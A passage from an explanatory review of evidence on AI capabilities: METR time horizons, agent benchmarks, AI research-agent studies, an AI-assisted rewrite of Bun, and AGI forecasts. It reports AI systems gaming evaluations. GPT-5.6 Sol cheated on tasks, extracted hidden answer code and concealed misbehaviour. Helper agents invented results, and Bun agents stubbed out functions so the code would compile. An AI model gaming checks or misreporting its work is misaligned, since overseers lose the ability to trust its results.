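Researchers also disagree about how models acquire such abilities. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems that were beyond it, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems that it could already solve occasionally. A measure called pass@k helps to separate these possibilities. It is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

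pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems before training. After training, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two.

| | One attempt per problem | 100 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 99.4% |
| After training | 80% | 80% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models are still far more useful. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. This fits DeepSeek's training method for R1,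 which has nothing to reinforce when every sampled answer is wrong.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues checked some of the written reasoning by hand, but a high pass@k on such questions is still weaker evidence of ability than the same score on proofs.

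Another reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu et al., Nvidia, 2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. This is evidence against a strict limit, though a model with a success rate of about 1% could still fail 256 times in a row. The starting model had also already learned from R1's worked solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning can add to a model trained only to predict text.

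New proofs are strong evidence that AI systems can produce arguments that were not in their training data. They are much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because nobody outside the companies can test the versions of GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra from before that training on the same problems. Comparing successive models is only a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 32 runs of GPT-5 with runs of other models from the same period, and estimated that unlimited attempts would still leave more than 30% of the problems unsolved. Astra has since solved nearly all of the hardest tier, which suggests that it does more than reliably solve the problems GPT-5 solved occasionally. But some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been faulty, and Astra's initial training also differed from GPT-5's.

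For long proofs, the two sides of the dispute may disagree less than they appear to. If a proof needs six ideas and a model finds each with probability 10%, it will find the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the model will succeed about half the time. Yue and colleagues could say that the training only made existing steps more reliable, but nobody would have run the million attempts needed to get the proof from the original model.

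## Performance on long professional tasks

Few kinds of professional work have an automatic checker like Lean, and most don't divide into steps as neatly as a proof or a puzzle does. Researchers compare tasks as different as fixing a bug and training a small model by measuring how long each takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the professionals' successful attempts, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from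 a quality check. Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results.

METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. We can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and *b* is 1, the probability is 80% at 15 minutes, which is the agent's 80% horizon, and 20% at four hours.

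A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The first four figures below come from a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January.

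| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

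The growth in horizons is much more certain than any single figure. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks and more than 50% longer on the newer set, although the model had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

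The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under several assumptions about these times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Another possible bias, still untested, is that if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look too short, which could change the doubling time as well.

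### Three figures for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended mostly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
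| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a strong model. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits it with work it didn't do.

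METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

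Ordinary work is less tidy than most of METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running tests on it. METR also likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would often be faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons in these fields also grew exponentially but started from different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

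Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart implies. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, so both sets of figures could be accurate. But if Naam is right, a horizon measured on tidy tasks is a poor guide to what an agent can do in an ordinary job.

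### A constant risk per minute

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail more often at longer tasks. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does:

probability of success = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This is the formula for horizon length again, with minutes in place of steps. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

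80% horizon = *h* × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32 × *h*

The model therefore predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

METR's estimates from its original set of tasks allow a check at 80%:

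| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 52 minutes | 32 minutes | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |

Ord's model is roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but greatly overestimates Opus 4.5's performance. The estimates have wide margins of error, so the exact ratios mean little, but all three are below the prediction.

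A likely reason is that tasks of the same length carry very different risks of failure. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed in all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all these tasks carried the same risk of failure per minute, GPT-5 should have succeeded every time on at most about 7% of them and failed every time on at most about 5%.

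Mixing easy and hard tasks also lowers the ratio. If an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, its overall success rate falls to 80% at a task length of about 7 minutes and to 50% at about 44 minutes. The ratio is then 0.16, although the risk within each task is constant.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, whereas if the risk of failure per minute were constant, an agent that succeeds at 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed at only 46% of 30-minute ones. His result means that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is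 much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

If an agent fails because of occasional slips, checking its work and trying again will help, as voting did for Tower of Hanoi. But more attempts of the same kind would probably achieve little on the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, because it seems to have lacked some knowledge, method or judgement that those tasks required.

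### Work spread across thousands of files

Several benchmarks are designed to resemble office work more closely than METR's tasks do. OpenAI's GDPval, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), draws on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, and the best models' results were already approaching the experts' in quality. But a GDPval prompt contains all the information the model needs, whereas employees often have to find it. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, released on 2 November 2026, partly to test how well models find information themselves.

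Under30CEO reports that GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. Each task takes place in a simulated workplace with a default limit of eight hours. In the finance example, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, at 12%, and nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law.

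These scores show that the models rarely finished the work correctly, but not why. A model could miss a file, misread it, forget it or choose the wrong analysis, and the score would be the same. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so some failures don't reflect a lack of ability. There is also no human score for comparison, so we can't tell how often a professional with eight hours would pass.

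Low scores on such tests can rise quickly. In January, *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced tests of work in professional services, including consulting and corporate law, and the best model solved 24.0% of the tasks. The best score is now 59.1% on the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' own version of the test. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but such a large difference probably reflects some real progress. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) caution that the tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents are still too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole job.

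The Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), which Google DeepMind developed with Artificial Analysis, gives more information about one source of failure, perception. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* describes the benchmark's 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. In one task, the agent receives the plans, cross-sections and exterior drawings of a five-storey building. It has to check whether the doors and windows match across these drawings, then prepare a presentation showing any mistakes.

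Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.6% on the harder criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. The differences are too small to show which model is best. These figures measure the weighted average share of requirements met, not the share of tasks completed, so they are consistent with the 12% on GDPx. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 57% of the time would meet all ten about once in 300 attempts. Real requirements are not independent, but a report that meets half of them can still be unusable.

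The researchers also removed Gemini's tool for viewing images directly. Gemini instead wrote scripts, used image-recognition software and turned pictures into text characters. Its score on the harder criteria fell by only 5.94 percentage points, though it read 85% more tokens, and the drop was larger for some complex images, such as medical ones. Perception could still be a serious problem, because the experiment doesn't measure how accurately Gemini interprets the images it views, such as whether it notices a misplaced window in a drawing.

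An AI grader checked the finished files. It agreed with human experts on 96.2% of individual judgements in a sample of 50 tasks, so grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the missing points.

### Two unpublished research papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' failures in far more detail, but on only two tasks. The tasks were the central questions of two unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not find the answers online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

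For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, access to the web, rented graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on model use. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

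Judgement was a much bigger problem. The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors', but rejected them after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. After a few methods of detecting changed data failed, one agent concluded that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents also failed to revise their plans. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and never tried a fundamentally different one in the remaining days. Both agents could adapt in small ways, and often reran experiments or added checks. But when an AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

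Many of the AI reviews raised the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. An AI that recognizes poor research could help train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as good.

Other failures looked more like memory lapses. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then broke them days later, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. The harness was partly responsible, because a bug forced it to restart one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, losing some context each time. The bug probably doesn't explain the main result, since both runs failed in much the same way despite the different number of restarts. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex,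 and saw nearly all the same problems.

Neither model managed its resources well. The Opus agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline. Sol spent all its money in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

The agents' reports of their own work were better than their research. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted results in the papers. Helper agents misreported or invented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case. In the repeat experiment, Sol also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. Yet Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, and METR also observed it concealing misbehaviour. Honest reporting therefore seems to depend on the setting,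 perhaps including whether there is an automatic score to exploit.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. These biases matter less because the verdict wasn't close. The study doesn't establish what stronger models could do, since Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its best model, Fable 5, to do advanced AI research.

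Agents did far better on a research problem with a numerical score. Anthropic asked nine agents to improve a method for training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had 800 hours of combined working time, so the comparison wasn't equal. But they could see from each experiment's score whether they were getting closer, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what would count as progress.

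Researchers can keep the decisions about direction and delegate the rest to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. By October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which largely assisted human researchers who remained in control. Staff using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Such estimates are subjective, and faster individual work may not speed up the whole project equally.

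### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026, Claude agents translated Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust in eleven days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and suffered from memory errors that Rust can often detect before a program runs. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the rewrite, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, at a cost of about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

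A year's work by three people is roughly 6,000 hours, but this doesn't mean Fable 5 had a 6,000-hour time horizon. Much of the work was translating 1,448 files and fixing separate errors, so it was closer to METR's thousand mathematics problems than to a single long task. Bun's size made the rewrite expensive and hard to coordinate, but no single agent had to keep the whole project in its context window.

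The agents also had an unusually clear target, because the old code specified almost everything the new code had to do and Sumner asked for a close translation rather than a redesign. Before starting, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents listed how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. He then tried the process on three files before extending it to the rest. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had nothing comparable to copy, and most of the decisions they made badly were ones Sumner's agents didn't face.

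Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check both the old and new versions. They included more than a million individual checks on some systems. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first translation in about two days, but it didn't compile. The agents used the compiler's roughly 16,000 error messages as a list of things to fix. Once the program ran, the tests provided a similar list. Within two days of the first complete test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

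Working in parallel saved time but caused problems. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, and some soon began running commands that disrupted the others' unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude forbid those commands and divide the agents among four copies of the code. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

For each agent writing code, at least two others looked for mistakes. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the program would free the same memory twice, although the code compiled without errors. AI reviewers had also criticized the research papers, to little effect. In Bun, the reviewers could usually point to a specific fault and its correction, which is much easier to act on than a complaint that a research question needs a better approach.

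Sumner's supervision mattered even with these checks. When he asked the agents to make everything compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which compiled but defeated the purpose of the project. Some also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of explanation. For most of the eleven days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when he saw a recurring problem.

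It's unclear how much each of these features contributed, because nobody has repeated the project without the tests, the parallel agents or Sumner. The project also cost 55 times what Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each paper, and it used a stronger model. Sumner has an interest in presenting Anthropic's product favourably, but some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, which runs on Bun.

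The new version passed all the tests before Sumner adopted it, but it introduced at least 19 errors, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that checked a condition and also updated a list of files. The line looked almost the same in both languages, but Zig always ran it, while Rust ran it during development and removed it from the version for users. In that version the list was no longer updated, so reloading edited files sometimes failed.

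## Forecasts drawn from the limits

Forecasters draw opposite conclusions from evidence like this. Some think AI systems lack an ability that more of the same training won't supply, so human-level AI will need new ideas and probably a long time. Others point out that models keep passing measured limits at a fairly steady rate, and they expect that rate to continue.

### The argument from a missing ability

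Yann LeCun's argument about compounding errors is one version of the sceptical case, but it doesn't rule out error rates low enough for very long tasks. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay from 2025, makes a more careful case with four premises:

- Models fail at tasks that look easy next to what they can already do.
- Training on those particular tasks would fix the failures, so what the models lack is the ability to generalize from the rest of their training.
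- A general intelligence has to handle problems that nobody trained it for.
- Larger models and longer chains of reasoning won't supply the missing ability.

The essay's main example is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three gaps on a three-by-three board. Asked for the shortest solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, although its reasoning included several claimed checks of the answer. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum. The true minimum is 15, because each move shifts one piece by one square, the pieces' distances from their targets add up to 15, and a 15-move solution exists. When the writer began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found the answer. Evidently, a model from early 2025 could fail to use a method that it was able to describe.

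This failure didn't last. Readers of the essay reported that OpenAI's o1 and o3 solved the puzzle by writing a search program, and that o4-mini also found a 15-move solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search but didn't run it, and answered 23. The essay also reports that o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same trick. GPT-5 later lost the same way, but its reasoning version blocked the trick and won.

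The essay discounts such successes in advance because developers can train a model on any puzzle that becomes famous. The concern about contamination is fair, but discounting every success makes the prediction hard to refute, since anyone who searches long enough will find a simple task that a model fails. People also fail some simple tasks. One reader who tried the sliding puzzle using only typed text repeatedly lost track of pieces before reaching the answer.

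The fourth premise looks weakest. The writer was initially about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't make a difference, but lowered this to at most 30% after discussing it with readers. A model could learn general habits, such as checking whether anything it has written contradicts an earlier detail, and these would catch many different errors.

Simple failures have become rarer since then. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that by March 2026 the first models had roughly reached human level on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Models had scored half as well a year and a half earlier. But failures still occur when models answer without reasoning first. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended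 walking, which would leave the car at home. All four gave the same answer word for word, so this is better described as one inherited mistake than four independent failures.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, bases his argument on how models are trained rather than on puzzles. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that developers train models separately to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a model trained in advance on most valuable tasks could do a large share of the work without learning much afterwards, a possibility his argument leaves out. Patel has since moved his forecasts earlier.

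Both sides also appeal to past predictions. A reader of the 2025 essay cited Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, as having claimed many limits that the next models passed within months. The essayist replied that enthusiasts have been wrong just as regularly, because they said each new model had stopped applying templates and it then made the same sort of mistake. Both claims can be true, since models have usually passed particular limits quickly and new models have usually had other odd weaknesses.

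### The argument from a steady trend

The nonprofit AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that this requires an 80% time horizon of one year and that horizons double every four months.

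We can do a simple version of the calculation ourselves. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the remaining time is

4 months × log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 37 months

which leads to spring 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, presumably because the group's model also lets AI speed up AI research. The group had previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which would add 14 months to this calculation. Kokotajlo had previously required a horizon of three years instead of one, which would add only about six. The result therefore depends more on the growth rate than on where the finishing line is.

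Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) still admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the finishing line is a serious problem, because it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to replace engineers. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work. If engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and doubling the gain repeatedly would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

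In November, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before sharply changed the group's forecasts. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

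Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. These are the main estimates behind the forecast:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
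| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because they rely on much of the same evidence from the same company. In August, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast. The February 2027 estimate therefore comes from a small, extreme part of a model that its developers now suspect is wrong. The developers tried to find out why it had failed but reached no firm conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

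METR's estimate may be too high. Infobae reports that METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

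Outsiders also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. Naam notes that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

### Whether the trend will continue

Growth in time horizons had not slowed by late 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

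*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can quickly increase that amount tenfold by shifting resources from other work, and the share is still only 10%. Once the share is 50%, another tenfold increase requires much more computing power in total. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, also expects growth to slow appreciably from 2027. The November figures count against a slowdown in most of 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is the same tenfold growth per year, but they don't cover 2027.

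It's also unclear what "steady" progress means. Fithian's reanalysis showed that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for models. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer. A straight line on a chart therefore doesn't show that models gain the same amount of ability each year. This objection equally undermines claims that AI progress is stalling, because whether a line flattens also depends on the scale.

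### Whether benchmark scores stand for reliable work

Data from inside AI companies offer a check on the benchmarks. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

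If the 33-fold gap stays constant, it shifts forecasts by only about 20 months, because it equals about five doublings at four months each. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, extrapolations from METR's chart are wrong about the speed of progress as well as its current level.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's success rates for March and October 2026, which allow a rough test. The last two rows below are estimates from fitting the kind of curve METR uses through each month's two success rates. They assume the tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

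| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. Two data points per month are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the measured range, though the last one happens to match Naam's. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as their trust in them grew. If bad instructions or broken tools make some tasks impossible, success will stay below 100% however good the model is, which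 makes the 80% horizon appear not to grow.

How accurate the *AI 2027* scenario looks depends on what we measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is accelerating research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule, while Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. They could both be right, because Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant. A tool can accelerate a project by speeding up many small pieces of work, even if it can't complete a month's work on its own.

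### What surveys of experts asked

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records. In April and May 2026, it asked whether most members of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

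The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters' median date was 2047. News reports often omit the condition. Combining the median answers gives an overall chance of only about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), which doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Question wording can move such dates by decades. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform people at every task and 2116 for when all human occupations would be fully automatable, even though a machine that can do every task better could presumably do every job. The Forecasting Research Institute's question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI will exist.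 The institute had to revise its first report after critics objected to how it presented another indirect question of this kind, as described in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

Definitions don't fully explain the disagreement between the experts and the AI Futures Project. The project gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028, and that standard is at least as demanding as the institute's. The survey also predates GPT-6 Astra, the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, all of which may have changed some experts' minds. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

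### How earlier forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | happened in July 2025 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040: experts 60% (November 2025) | Alpöge's Riemann proof with Claude, November 2026; the Clay Institute has not recognized it |
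| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours (April–May 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI makes research at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026: under 4% (August 2026) | METR's estimate implies about 1.7 |

The Olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), and the Millennium Prize forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). A 60% chance by 2040 is consistent with success in 2026. But if the experts had expected the same chance every year, they would have given the first year only about 6%, and they probably thought later years were likelier, which would make the first-year figure lower still.

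Specialists who follow AI closely made similar mistakes. ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people to finish its games, but Astra used fewer when it could keep its reasoning. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reports that her January prediction for the year-end time horizon looked clearly too low by early March. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's investigators hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic either.

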